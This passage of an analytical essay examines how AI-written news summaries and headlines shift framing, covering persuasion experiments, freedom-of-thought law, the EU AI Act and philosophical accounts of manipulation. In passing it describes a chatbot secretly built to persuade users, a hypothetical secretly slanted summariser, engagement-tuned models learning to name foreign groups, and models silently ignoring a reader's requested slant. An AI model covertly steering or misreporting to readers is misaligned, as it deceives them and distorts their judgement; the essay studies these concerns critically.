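The researchers asked for opinions right after people read the summaries but not again later, so it is unknown how long such a shift lasts. The best clue comes from a separate test by Velez and colleagues, who paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. The effect was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later. If it kept shrinking at that rate, half would be gone after about four weeks and over 90% after fourteen. Both effect estimates have wide margins of error, so the real rate could be quite different. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* also found that AI conversations reduced people's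 confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days.

Reading summaries every day might renew the effect before it fades, but opinions in the hidden-argument experiment didn't drift further over the weeks. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for the argument didn't change their minds more, either.

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) make the general sceptical case in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*. They expect that most people will go on consuming relatively little political news, and that changing public opinion durably and on a large scale will remain difficult whatever the technology. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of AI and elections, adds that any message has to compete in a crowded media environment, and that social, economic and personal circumstances often influence votes more than AI content does. (Velez is an author of both the field experiment and the preprint with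 Nyhan, so the two aren't fully independent.)

The point about low news use is strong for chatbots. Elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the US midterms, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite. The point is weaker for search, where most US adults say they read AI summaries, because someone can encounter political framing there without meaning to start a political conversation.

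Competing sources should help too, but on the mock search pages they didn't always cancel a summary's effect. They help least when a person reads only the summary.

In a hypothetical referendum with a million voters, 200,000 people read AI summaries of the issue that all lean the same way, and one reader in 100 changes sides, which makes 2,000 switched votes. If half of those people change back by polling day, the remaining 1,000 alter the margin by 0.2 percentage points, enough to change the result only if the referendum is extremely close. If half the summaries leaned the other way, the effects would cancel out.

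The overall effect therefore depends largely on whether different models make the same mistakes. Models may not offset each other the way newspapers with opposite politics partly do. All five models in the Springfield study added "Haitian" at similar rates, and the browsers in the audit moved neutral immigration articles to the left more often than to the right. I worry less that a small, shared lean on one subject could threaten elections than that it could steadily influence how people see a particular group.

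Readers might also pass on a summary's frame in what they write. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated social media in which users' comments improved in quality and became more similar to the AI summary they had seen. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found that AI editing tools systematically changed the direction of people's posts on contested topics. Other readers then see those comments and posts, but not the summary or tool that influenced them.

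In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world, despite the impressive results in studies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, thinks that turning this ability into real influence may be difficult. These are fair objections to predictions of mass manipulation, but weaker evidence against framing drift, because an effect of a tenth of a point would not be visible in an election result or an opinion poll. Only an experiment that compared readers with and without the changed frame could detect it.

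### The missing experiment on identity terms

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect on readers of an identity term added by a model. Raman and colleagues counted such terms but didn't test whether they changed readers' views of Haitians. The history, search and discussion experiments changed whole texts rather than single terms.

Khatiwada and colleagues came across such a change by accident while considering an article about a bombing and a travel ban. One rewritten version left out that the bomber was Egyptian. One of their expert reviewers objected that this hid an important fact, since Egypt wasn't among the banned countries. The researchers chose the FEMA article instead, so participants never saw that version.

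An experiment could start with real articles for which a current model added an identity term that the published headline lacked. For each article, the researchers would prepare versions like these:

| Version | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Model's headline | "Council votes to close Venezuelan migrant shelter after complaints" |
| Same headline without the term | "Council votes to close Mill Street shelter after complaints" |
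| Same headline with another group | "Council votes to close Norwegian migrant shelter after complaints" |
| Published headline | "Council votes 5–4 to close Mill Street shelter" |

Comparing the first two versions isolates the effect of the identity term. "Mill Street" keeps the headlines the same length, so length can't explain a difference. The third version, which would need an invented story, shows whether readers react to this group in particular or to the mention of any foreign group. The published headline shows the combined effect of everything the model changed.

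Studies of headlines about rumours should vary both whether the headline names the group the rumour is about and whether it includes the correction. That would make four versions of a Springfield headline, from "Trump repeats claim about immigrants eating pets" to "Trump repeats baseless claim about Haitian immigrants eating pets". Comparing the four would show whether naming the group does harm mainly when the correction is missing. An invented rumour about an invented town would be better, because many Americans already know the real one. The researchers should tell participants the truth at the end.

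Each person would see the test headline among about ten others, as in a news feed, so that its purpose wasn't obvious. Half would also read the article, which names the group anyway, so the term in the headline should affect them less. If it affects them just as much, the term's prominence matters, not only the information it conveys.

The questions afterwards should cover more than whether readers lean left or right. Researchers could ask how warmly people feel towards Venezuelans and other groups, whether they believe the rumour, what share of the shelter's residents they think are migrants, and what immigration policy they support. They should ask again three weeks later. A headline could make people colder towards Venezuelans without changing their vote, and a general political scale like the one in the history experiment might not detect that.

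The study would need many stories as well as many people. With only one or two stories, the researchers couldn't tell whether a result came from the identity term or from something peculiar to those stories. An identity term may also increase sympathy in some kinds of story and reduce it in others, so the effects could cancel out in the average. The researchers should therefore predict the direction of the effect for each kind of story in advance and report the results for each kind separately.

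The number of people depends on how small an effect the researchers want to find. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 16 / *d*²

people. An effect of 0.14, like that of the default history summaries, requires about 800 people per version. One word in one headline will probably do less than a whole summary, and an effect of 0.05 would require 6,400 per version. Showing each person several test headlines would reduce that number. With groups of 45, as in the FEMA study, researchers would almost certainly miss an effect of that size, and their failure to find one would tell them very little.

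## Does framing drift interfere with the right to freedom of thought?

Ordinary framing drift probably does not violate the right to freedom of thought under current international law. The law clearly forbids coercing people into an opinion, and a news summary does not coerce anyone. Some legal scholars think the right also forbids manipulation. That could cover a company that secretly slanted its summaries, but it is unlikely to cover a model that adds "Haitian" to a headline because of how it was trained.

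Raman and colleagues make the weaker claim that AI-written headlines put the right to freedom of thought at risk, and they rate both the severity and the likelihood of the harm as high. Their measurements of partisan slant don't support those ratings, so the ratings have to depend mostly on the identity terms.

### Why thought is absolute and expression is not

The *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) is a United Nations treaty that binds the states that have joined it. Article 18(1) gives everyone the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and Article 19(1) gives everyone the right to "hold opinions without interference". Article 19(2) separately covers freedom of expression, which includes the freedom to seek, receive and impart information.

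States may restrict expression if the restriction is set out in law and necessary to protect certain interests, such as other people's reputations or public order, but they may not restrict thought. *General comment No. 22* (1993), by the UN Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the treaty, interprets Article 18 as protecting thought "on all matters" without any limitations. A state cannot suspend Article 18 even in a national emergency. The Committee takes the same view of the right to hold opinions in *General comment No. 34* (2011).

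The usual reason for the difference is that a thought harms nobody else until someone acts on it or expresses it. The state may not punish a neighbour of the Mill Street shelter for believing that all Venezuelans should leave the country, but Article 20(2) requires it to have a law against publishing a call to attack the residents.

A court can weigh a state's restriction on expression against its purpose, but freedom of thought is protected absolutely, so no public interest can justify interfering with it. This makes the right awkward to apply to headlines, because the whole dispute is then about what counts as interference.

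### Where influence becomes interference

The treaty doesn't define interference, but the Committee came close to defining it while drafting its 2011 comment. *Draft general comment No. 34* (O'Flaherty, 2010), an early version by Committee member Michael O'Flaherty, treated "normal discourse" in which people try to change one another's minds as compatible with freedom of opinion. It prohibited any "coerced effort to shape opinion", such as offering prisoners better conditions and a better chance of parole to influence their politics.

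The sentence about normal discourse was gone by March 2011, when the Committee debated the paragraph. According to Ali and Montgomery's notes, *Human Rights Committee Discussions on Draft General Comment No. 34* (2011), the British member Sir Nigel Rodley objected to the phrase about shaping opinion because the Committee often asks states to shape opinion, for instance where racism is a problem. His concern was coercion. The final text prohibits "any form of effort to coerce the holding or not holding of any opinion" and doesn't mention shaping.

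O'Flaherty told the meeting that the rule came from a South Korean case about brainwashing in prison, which is a very different situation from reading an article summary in a browser.

The fullest attempt to define the right is *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021), a report by Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief. It proposes four elements: people need not reveal their thoughts, nobody may punish them for their thoughts, nobody may impermissibly alter their thoughts, and states should foster conditions for thinking freely. A rapporteur's report doesn't bind states, and Shaheed presents this one as a first attempt that leaves the main debates open. More than 100 national constitutions recognise freedom of thought, but Shaheed found that courts had hardly used it. The Human Rights Committee had considered it in at most one case, the South Korean one.

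Framing drift could only fall under the ban on altering thoughts. Shaheed reports that scholars divide impermissible alteration into three kinds:

- Coercion works through force or threats, including threats to someone's education, job or medical care.
- Modification changes the brain directly, for example by drugs or electrical stimulation, without free and informed consent.
- Manipulation takes control of someone's ordinary psychological processes, often by exploiting unequal power.

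Manipulation is the only kind of interference that could plausibly describe a headline, and it has the least support in law. The Covenant's drafters reasoned that coercion did not include "moral or intellectual persuasion". The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, whose work Shaheed cites, presume that influences working through conscious, uncoerced processes are legitimate, but allow exceptions. Shaheed's report also records a warning from ADF International, a Christian legal organisation, that the right does not shield anyone "from the thoughts of others".

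Some scholars would also extend the right to cover diaries and search histories, on the grounds that thinking can take place partly outside the head. Shaheed cites Bublitz, the lawyer Susie Alegre and the psychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones, among others, for this idea. On that view, someone who types a question about Mill Street into a search engine is already thinking, and a generated answer intervenes in that thinking more directly than a newspaper delivered to their door does. Shaheed is wary of this view. If a search history counted as thought, it would have absolute protection, and the police could presumably never read one, even with a warrant.

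### Four questions about manipulation

Shaheed suggests judging whether an influence is manipulative by asking about consent, concealment, unequal power and harm. The table applies these criteria to an ordinary browser summary of the Mill Street vote, and to a summary from a company that has secretly told its model to put the residents' nationality first and leave out anything in their favour.

| Question | Ordinary summary that drifts | Secretly slanted summary |
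| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the reader consent? | To a summary, though not to a new frame | To a summary, though not to a campaign |
| Would a reasonable person notice the intended influence? | Nobody intends one | No, because the company hides it |
| Does someone use unequal power to promote one narrative? | The company has the power but isn't using it that way | Yes |
| Is there harm? | Usually small or unknown | Intended, and possibly serious for the residents |

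The secret instruction looks like manipulation by nearly all of the questions. The ordinary summary is harder to classify because the questions are about someone who influences others on purpose, and drift usually happens without a purpose. If we looked only at effects, a sub-editor who wrote a clumsy headline by accident would also be manipulating people.

AI summaries do resemble a practice that worries Shaheed. Technology companies choose what to show and what to omit, often without telling users how or why, and this allegedly distorts the information people think with. He cites experiments in which search rankings shifted the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. But the researchers biased those rankings on purpose, so the experiments are closer to the right-hand column of the table.

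### From headlines to a risk

Raman and colleagues don't set out their argument as a list, but it has roughly these steps:

1. A headline influences how people judge an event, partly because many of them read nothing else.
2. Models frame events differently from the journalists whose headlines they would replace.
3. Readers can't easily notice the change or undo it, especially if they take the model's text to be authoritative or neutral.
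4. Influence of this kind makes it harder for people to reach independent judgements.
5. Using models to write headlines therefore puts freedom of thought at risk.

The Springfield data support the claim that models change the framing, at least for identity terms in one story. Raman and colleagues tested no readers, so the claims about readers rest on other research. People could plausibly miss the change. For example, readers of the rewritten FEMA article rated even a one-sided version as hardly more biased than the original.

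The weakest step in the argument is from influence to lost independence. If a headline leads someone to think about Haitians when they would otherwise have thought about immigrants, their judgement has a different starting point, but it may still be their own. The argument needs an account of which influences undermine independent judgement and which merely inform it. Raman and colleagues come closest to giving one with the phrase "consistently partisan", but by their own measure the headlines were not consistently partisan.

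They also describe freedom of thought as the right to hold opinions without interference and cite Article 18, although that wording is in Article 19(1). This matters little because both rights are absolute. Shaheed quotes a commentary that treats thought as the process and opinion as its result, which would make a frame more relevant to Article 18.

In fairness, Raman and colleagues describe a risk, which is less than a violation. They wrote their method for companies that want to find problems early, and a company can sensibly worry about readers' independence before a court defines it.

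### Where the "high" ratings come from

The method adapts the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which separate a state's duty to protect human rights from a company's responsibility to respect them. Companies should judge a possible harm by its scale, scope and remediability. Raman and colleagues add likelihood, as many consultants in the field do, and reach these ratings for AI-written political headlines:

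| Criterion | Meaning | Access to information | Freedom of thought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | How severe the harm would be | Medium | High |
| Scope | How many people, or which groups, it would affect | High | Medium |
| Likelihood | How probable it is | Medium | High |
| Remediability | How feasible it is to put right | Limited | Limited |

Raman and colleagues' two likelihood ratings are hard to reconcile. Models left the false claim about pets uncorrected in 18.5% of headlines, which they rate as a medium likelihood. They rate the likelihood of harm to freedom of thought as high, but found significant partisan amplification in only 3.0% of cases and a flipped slant in 0.2%. Even Gemini, the worst model on this measure, amplified or flipped the slant in only about 6% of cases.

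So the likelihood rating must come from the identity terms. The share of headlines that named Haitians' ethnicity rose by 58 to 69 percentage points, and a change that large is likely to recur in similar stories. But the study's design counts identity terms under scope, and measures scale and likelihood by the share of headlines whose slant grew stronger or reversed. Following that design would give a low likelihood rating.

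If the identity terms do count towards likelihood, the rating depends on whether naming Haitians is a harm. Raman and colleagues write that removing the name could hide the fact that the rumour targeted an ethnic group, while overemphasising it could reinforce harmful associations. Both worries are reasonable, but together they make almost any departure from the original headline a risk, and a second human editor would depart from it too. The counts show that models change who the headline names, but they can't show that this change leaves readers less free.

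The reason Raman and colleagues give for the high scale rating, the importance of access to information for "cognitive autonomy", is also odd. It explains why access matters, but not how badly a headline damages anyone's thinking, and they rate the scale of harm to access itself as only medium. A few lines later they write that severe harms are rare. Yet they rate both scale and likelihood as high, when rare, severe harms would have a low likelihood and common, mild ones would have a low scale.

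By the method's definition, likelihood should also reflect how often people use a model for the task. Nobody has measured this for headlines, but a hypothetical example shows how much it matters. Suppose models draft one in ten political headlines and editors publish half of those drafts unchanged. A partisan shift in 3.2% of drafts would then affect 0.1 × 0.5 × 3.2%, or 0.16%, of published headlines. For a story like Springfield, the average rise of about 66 percentage points in ethnicity terms would add such a term to about 3.3% of published headlines.

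The "limited" rating for remediability is easier to defend. People who see a headline on social media may never see a correction, and Raman and colleagues argue that a first impression is hard to change. Harm from a phone alert or browser summary would be harder to put right than in the newsroom setting they studied, because there is no editor to stop a bad one before it goes out. But first impressions can fade. In the social media test by Velez and colleagues, the effect of a secretly biased chatbot shrank by about 40% in three weeks.

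A more defensible assessment would rate partisan shift and changes in identity terms separately. For this one story, a partisan shift was unlikely and a change in identity terms was very likely. We can't know how severe either is until someone tests readers.

### All news has a frame

Every headline frames its story, so if framing interfered with freedom of thought, every newspaper would be interfering with it. Raman and colleagues anticipate this objection by assuming that no frame is neutral, measuring only the change from the original headline, and accepting that a change can be an improvement.

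That answers the objection for the purpose of measuring drift, but it doesn't explain why the law should permit the journalist's frame and not the model's. A better reply is that newspapers frame the same story differently. Readers can compare the two Mill Street headlines, whereas a handful of models might give millions of readers the same frame.

This is a serious concern, but it falls mainly under freedom of expression rather than freedom of thought. Under that right, the UN Human Rights Committee asks states to encourage "an independent and diverse media" so that people, including ethnic minorities, can receive a wide range of information. A state can act on this duty without proving that any summary interfered with anybody's thoughts.

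### An absolute right would forbid ordinary editing

If a court ruled that adding "Venezuelan" to the Mill Street headline interfered with readers' freedom of thought, the publisher could not defend the change by arguing that the word was accurate, relevant or in the public interest, because the right is absolute. The same would apply to a human editor who added the word, or who removed it, if removing it also changed how readers saw the vote.

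Supporters of a broad right can answer that it would cover only manipulation, and that most editing is open and honest. This distinguishes editing from the case of the company with the secret instruction, but not from ordinary drift, which has no hidden purpose either. Extending the right to more kinds of everyday influence makes it harder to keep absolute, and a right that courts balance against other interests would protect prisoners and dissidents less well. Shaheed reports that experts caution against laws banning all forms of thought alteration, because such laws might stop legitimate persuasion and medical innovation.

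Eight governments agreed in the *Nordic-Baltic Statement on freedom of religion and belief* (2021) that the right to freedom of thought is underdeveloped and poorly understood, especially where it meets freedom of expression.

### Private companies and no coercion

Freedom of thought can still be at issue when private companies make the browsers and chatbots. Human rights treaties bind states, but according to the UN Human Rights Committee, states must also protect people from private actors who impair their freedom of opinion, as far as the right can apply between private parties. During the 2011 debate, one organisation worried that the rule on coercion seemed to cover only the state. O'Flaherty suggested adding private actors. Ali and Montgomery recorded that another member, Krister Thelin, hesitated over the wording, because naming private actors in one place might imply that other paragraphs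 left them out.

The lack of coercion matters more, because a reader can ignore a summary without losing anything, and can open the article or read another newspaper. The argument that framing drift interferes with the right therefore depends on the claim that manipulation is enough to violate it without coercion, which is still only a proposal by scholars.

The case would change if a government required every browser to describe protesters as rioters and blocked the original articles. Shaheed cites a former judge of the European Court of Human Rights who argued that people without the necessary information cannot think freely, so propaganda and censorship could undermine the right to freedom of thought. Even then, lawyers would probably find it easier to rely on the freedom to receive information, because they would need to prove the censorship but not its effect on anyone's mind.

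### Publishers' freedom of expression

A law against unwanted frames would restrict publishers, whose freedom of expression includes choosing a headline. The state would have to show that the restriction was necessary and proportionate, and that a ban on something as vague as "biased framing" was precise enough for an editor to follow. Officials would also have to decide which frame was right. Shaheed reports a similar fear that a government could use the supposed duty to create good conditions for free thought as an excuse to control information.

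But publishers often have reason to oppose AI rewriting. When a browser turns "Council abandons 120 shelter residents" into "Council votes to close shelter", the newspaper loses control of its message. Requiring the browser company to disclose its instructions to the model would leave the newspaper free to write what it liked. The browser company could still claim freedom of expression for its summaries, but a duty to disclose would be far easier to justify than a ban. Companies can also meet their responsibility under the United Nations principles voluntarily, without restricting anyone's speech.

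### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union has a more specific rule. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, in force as a prohibition since February 2025, bans certain AI systems outright. Four conditions must all be met:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
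- They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, either to them or to someone else.

Ordinary drift would seldom meet any of these conditions. It is debatable whether a model can be "purposefully" manipulative when nobody at the company meant it to be. The Act does count unintended effects on behaviour, but they have to be substantial. GPT-4o's default history summaries moved readers' opinions by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Opinions can also change without affecting decisions, so someone who thinks slightly worse of Haitians after reading a headline may not do anything differently.

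Significant harm would also be hard to prove from one headline, since a reader usually sees many and can rarely say which of them mattered. But the harm can fall on people other than the reader, which makes the ban more relevant to identity terms. Suppose a company secretly set its summariser to keep a group's name in every rumour and delete the corrections, and readers then attacked members of that group. The harm to the victims would count even if they had never used the product.

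## Does it undermine readers' autonomy even if no right is violated?

An AI-written summary can undermine readers' autonomy even if it violates no right and breaks no law, though usually only slightly. Autonomy is a person's capacity to form judgements by their own reasoning and for reasons they could endorse. A summary most clearly interferes with it when readers wanted a plain report, had no practical way to notice that the framing had changed, and would have minded the change. Many summaries don't meet those conditions, and some probably help people judge for themselves.

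Most philosophical work on wrongful influence is about manipulation, which philosophers usually contrast with both rational persuasion and coercion. They disagree about what defines manipulation, which matters here because a model can change how a story is framed without anyone intending it.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019). A manipulator intentionally steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide, and the person isn't aware of this and couldn't easily become aware of it. The paper lists framing as one method. It stresses that the influence is hidden because people can take into account an influence they understand, such as a newspaper's known politics.

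Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that people can be manipulated even when they notice it. In one of his examples, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt, though she may know exactly what he is doing. Klenk also thinks that a focus on hiddenness wrongly puts the burden on victims. If influence no longer counts as manipulation once the victim notices it, governments may choose to teach the public to be alert rather than regulate the companies responsible.

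*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), the philosopher Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes his original view that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if too much of it goes to something less relevant, and this part of the account is the most useful for headlines. The headline "Romanian man arrested over bicycle theft" gives readers no false belief about the arrest, but it draws their attention to the man's nationality, which doesn't explain anything.

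In the newer version of his account, Noggle defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and he holds that it is bad because mistakes are bad. But people often experience manipulation as a violation, and saying that they made a mistake doesn't seem to capture that.

Klenk's own definition has two conditions:

- The manipulator aims to make someone do, think or feel something by a particular method.
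- The manipulator disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the person may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

An editor who tests ten headlines and keeps the one that gets the most clicks would qualify as manipulative if they didn't care whether it told readers why the story mattered. Klenk first called such influence "careless". He explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, a Cardiff University blog post, that he dropped the word because it suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many plan cleverly.

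### Manipulation without an intention

As written, all three accounts require someone with an aim. Susser and colleagues include intention in their definition, Noggle's original account refers to an attempt, and Klenk requires an aim, although it need not be conscious. If a model puts "Haitian" in a headline only because the word appeared early in the article, it is hard to find an aim of the kind these accounts require.

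Klenk has since tried to cover such cases. In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, another of his posts, published by Cardiff University in 2024, he argues that an influence can be non-accidental without being intended, if what the system optimises for explains the influence. His example is YouTube's recommender system, which optimises for engagement.

Suppose a phone company trains the model that writes its news alerts on how often people tap them, and alerts naming a foreign group get more taps. The model will learn to name foreign groups even when they aren't relevant, and even if nobody at the company has thought about migrants. This looks like manipulation on Klenk's broader view. Ordinary preference tuning is a less convincing case, because raters may prefer a summary for being informative, and the training isn't meant to make readers think anything in particular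 about Venezuelans.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other ways to treat algorithms. Philosophers could drop the requirement of intent, keep it and deny that algorithms manipulate anyone, call the influence "manipulation-like", or trace the influence to a designer who didn't take enough care to prevent it. The last option suits framing drift best, because designers can do something about it. A developer who knows about the Springfield results and releases a headline tool without checking for added identity terms has less excuse than one who had no reason to suspect them.

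Whether someone manipulated a reader is a separate question from whether the reader's judgement suffered. A road sign pointing the wrong way misleads drivers whether a person or the wind turned it.

### The argument in five premises

Suppose Ruth opens an article about the Mill Street vote and presses the summary button. The article gives cost as the council's main reason for closing the shelter, but the summary gives the neighbours' complaints. An argument that this undermined her autonomy could run as follows:

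1. Ruth asked for a report of the article.
2. She received an interpretation that the article did not support.
3. She could not see that this had happened.
4. She would have objected if she had known.
5. When an influence on someone's judgement meets all these conditions, the judgement is less their own.

It is debatable whether Ruth asked only for a report. Every summary selects, so pressing the button means accepting somebody else's view of what matters. But that doesn't mean accepting whatever selection is made. A patient who speaks through an interpreter lets the interpreter choose the words, but would still be right to complain if the interpreter changed the symptoms. The premise that the reader asked only for a report is weaker for someone who asks a chatbot what to make of the vote, since they are asking for an interpretation.

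Whether the article supported the interpretation has to be judged case by case. In this example it did not, because the article gave a different main reason. But in the Springfield case, a model that put "Haitian" in the headline was often keeping the journalist's own emphasis.

Without a reason to check the summary, Ruth may well miss the change, as readers of the rewritten FEMA article mostly did. By the standard that Susser and colleagues set, she could easily have found it, because the article is open in the same browser window. But reading the whole article to check the summary defeats the summary's purpose. A phone alert takes a little more effort to check, and a search answer drawn from six sources takes much more.

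Some drift also can't be seen in any single text, such as a tool's tendency to name suspects' ethnicity mainly when they belong to a minority. In such cases, the premise that the drift is hidden is very hard to deny.

Nobody seems to have asked readers whether they would object. Their answers would surely differ, since one person may want the headline to name the shelter's residents and another may think the detail invites hostility. If autonomy depends on a person's own standards, the same summary could undermine one reader's autonomy and not another's, which is an odd result for anyone writing a rule. Researchers could show people an article with two summaries and ask which they would have wanted and whether they would feel misled by the other.

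Sarah Buss raises the most serious philosophical objection to the last premise. As the encyclopedia entry explains, she points out that a manipulated person still makes a choice, and that the manipulator usually relies on this. She also denies that an autonomous person would reject all such influence. Her main example is romantic love, which often involves a good deal of it. By her reasoning, Ruth still decides for herself what to think of the council.

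The entry replies that false information and other faulty states of mind make people worse at achieving ends they have chosen for themselves. If Ruth has resolved to vote against any councillor who closes a shelter just to save money, the summary will lead her to cast a vote that doesn't serve her own purpose, even though she makes the choice herself. This reply is persuasive when the summary hides something that matters to the reader's decision, but much less so when a model merely swaps one reasonable emphasis for another.

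So the argument succeeds for some summaries, and even then the loss of autonomy is a matter of degree and probably small. The argument also doesn't show that anyone wronged Ruth. A person or company wronged her only if they intended the change, or could have prevented it and didn't take reasonable care.

### When frames lose their power

Political scientists have found several conditions under which readers can resist a frame. In *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001), James Druckman had people read an article that framed a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of either free speech or public safety. The frame changed opinions when the article seemed to come from the New York Times but not when it seemed to come from the National Enquirer, a tabloid. Readers had apparently judged whether the source was credible.

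The source's politics can matter as well. In *Who Said What?*, Hartman and Weber (2009) also tested frames about a Klan rally, with 274 participants in their first experiment. Among people with strong ideological identities, a frame worked only when its source shared their ideology.

AI summaries could weaken this defence by removing the clues. A conservative who would discount a liberal columnist's frame may accept it from a chatbot that has blended the column into an answer. (A browser summary is less of a problem, because the newspaper's name is still on the page.)

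But the defence may not be worth keeping. Hartman and Weber found that the matching effect didn't depend on what the frame said. Ideologues on both sides were as ready to oppose the rally on grounds of safety as to support it on grounds of free speech. A reader who accepts whatever their own side says shows little independence, so a text without a partisan label might make some people think harder about its content.

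Discussion reduces the effect of a frame only if people bring different frames to it. In *Framing and Deliberation*, Druckman and Nelson (2003) gave people articles that presented campaign finance reform either as a threat to free speech or as a way to limit special interests. Some participants then discussed the issue in groups. The frame's effect persisted in groups where everyone had read the same frame, but disappeared in groups that mixed readers of both articles.

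Competing frames can have a similar effect without any conversation. Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, asked people about government spending on the poor. Some heard that it would help poor people get ahead, some heard that it would raise taxes, and some heard both. Either frame alone could pull people away from their general political principles. People who heard both were more likely to take the side that fitted those principles. They found the same pattern when they asked about a rally by an extremist group. This is close to a direct test of autonomy, because it measures whether people's opinions match values they already hold.

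But competing frames don't always balance each other. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, another 2007 paper, Chong and Druckman first identified which arguments about limiting urban growth people considered strong. They then gave participants different mixtures of strong and weak frames, some repeated. Strong frames on opposite sides tended to cancel out, but a strong frame usually beat a weak one, even when the weak one appeared more often. This is reassuring if people consider arguments strong because they are good, but a frightening argument can also seem strong.

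These experiments showed both frames to people who could not choose what to read. In an experiment on health care policy, political scientists instead let participants choose information over time. The participants held on to opinions they had formed from the first frame and rejected later frames. If the same happens with news, an AI summary has an advantage simply because readers often see it first.

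### When most readers get the same frame

A few models now write summaries for very large audiences, and this could remove the competition between frames that those results depend on. Suppose half the town reads that the council closed the shelter to save money and half reads that it did so because of complaints. A random group of four neighbours will include readers of both versions 87.5% of the time (1 − 2 × 0.5⁴). If 90% of the town reads about complaints, that falls to 34% (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴). In the other 66% of groups, all four neighbours will have read the same version, as in the conversations that left the frame's effect intact.

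This argument applies even if no reader is manipulated. Each person in the town may reason as well as any newspaper reader, and could have opened the article, but they lose the chance to meet someone who read it differently.

Shared news reports are not new, since hundreds of papers have long printed the same ones from the Associated Press. But each paper could write its own headline, and local editors could cut or add paragraphs. A popular AI system may summarise the stories of rival newspapers too.

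It is less certain that the models share a frame. The Springfield headlines suggest that they do, but the three browsers in the audit differed widely in how much they softened. Uniformity isn't bad in itself. If every model called the pet-eating rumour baseless, readers would be better informed than if half the models left the word out for variety. The danger is that if every model makes the same mistake, none of their summaries will correct it, and the people who would normally point it out may have read the same summary.

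### The case for calmer summaries

Many people would reply that summaries help independent judgement more than they harm it. Without them, few readers would study the full article, and the rest would see only a headline written to attract them, or nothing. A hundred clear words on who voted, why and with what effect give these readers more to reason with. People remembered more facts from GPT-4o's history summaries than from Wikipedia, and someone reading in a second language may gain even more.

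On Noggle's account, a calmer tone can help because it avoids provoking emotions that don't suit the situation. If a column calls councillors monsters over a budget dispute, a reader who acts on the disgust it provokes is making a mistake. A summary that reports the dispute plainly removes the cause of that disgust. A good summary is also more like a nutrition label than an advertisement, and Susser and colleagues don't consider nutrition labels manipulative because the labels encourage people to slow down and make better-informed decisions.

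The idea that ordinary readers can't cope with a frame is also somewhat condescending. The encyclopedia entry reports a similar complaint by Sarah Skwire about two economists who called various sales practices manipulative. She suggested they did so because they thought the customers' choices were irrational, and the entry notes that such reasoning can itself be used to undermine people's choices. Critics of AI summaries can be similarly tempted to call a summary manipulative when readers end up with opinions the critics dislike.

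This case is strong for most routine news. It is weaker when the news warrants strong feeling, because by Noggle's standard too little alarm is as much a fault as too much. A calm summary of the bus attack that omits the ethnic motive leaves readers less alarmed than they should be. Clarity can also make a wrong emphasis more convincing. No experiment appears to have tested whether softened news summaries bring people's judgements closer to their own values, as Sniderman and Theriault did for competing frames. Both the benefit and the harm of a calmer tone are therefore plausible but unproven.

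### Four cases

The three accounts give different verdicts on similar texts:

| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Faulty thinking (Noggle) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A human editor writes the model's exact headline | Manipulation only if the editor secretly means to exploit readers | Only if the editor tries to mislead their attention or feelings | If the editor wants a reaction and ignores whether the words reveal reasons |
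| A summary removes a partisan slur | No, without an intention to exploit | No, if the slur only provoked unwarranted anger | Possibly, if the system optimises only for approval |
| A reader requests their own side's view | No, because the reader knows | Possibly, if the summary induces a mistake | Possibly, if the tool is built only to please |
| A developer tunes the tone on purpose | Yes, if the tuning is secret and exploits a weakness | Yes, if the tone is meant not to suit the events | Yes, if the developer wants an effect and ignores reasons |

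If "Council votes to close Venezuelan migrant shelter after complaints" distorts a reader's judgement, it does so whether an editor or a model wrote it, so it is hard to object only to the model's version. There are still good reasons to worry more about the model. Readers may know a newspaper's politics and can complain to its editor, and the editor's choice affects one paper rather than every article that a popular tool summarises.

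An influence can be hidden without being wrong. If a columnist calls the councillors "traitors" and the summary calls them "councillors", readers can't see the change, but few would feel cheated. Many more would feel cheated if the summary removed a slur that was itself the news. If a report says the mayor called migrants "vermin", its summary has to include the word or at least make clear that he insulted them, since voters may want to judge him by it.

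A reader who asks for a conservative summary knows what kind of frame to expect. They may end up less well informed, but by their own choice. Things can still go wrong in two ways. A tool might infer the reader's politics from earlier conversations and slant the summary without the reader's consent. Or it might fail to follow the reader's request without telling them. In the tests of centre-collapse, several models often produced a centrist summary when instructed to write a right-leaning one. A reader who takes such a summary for the conservative view of the shelter vote is mistaken about what conservatives think.

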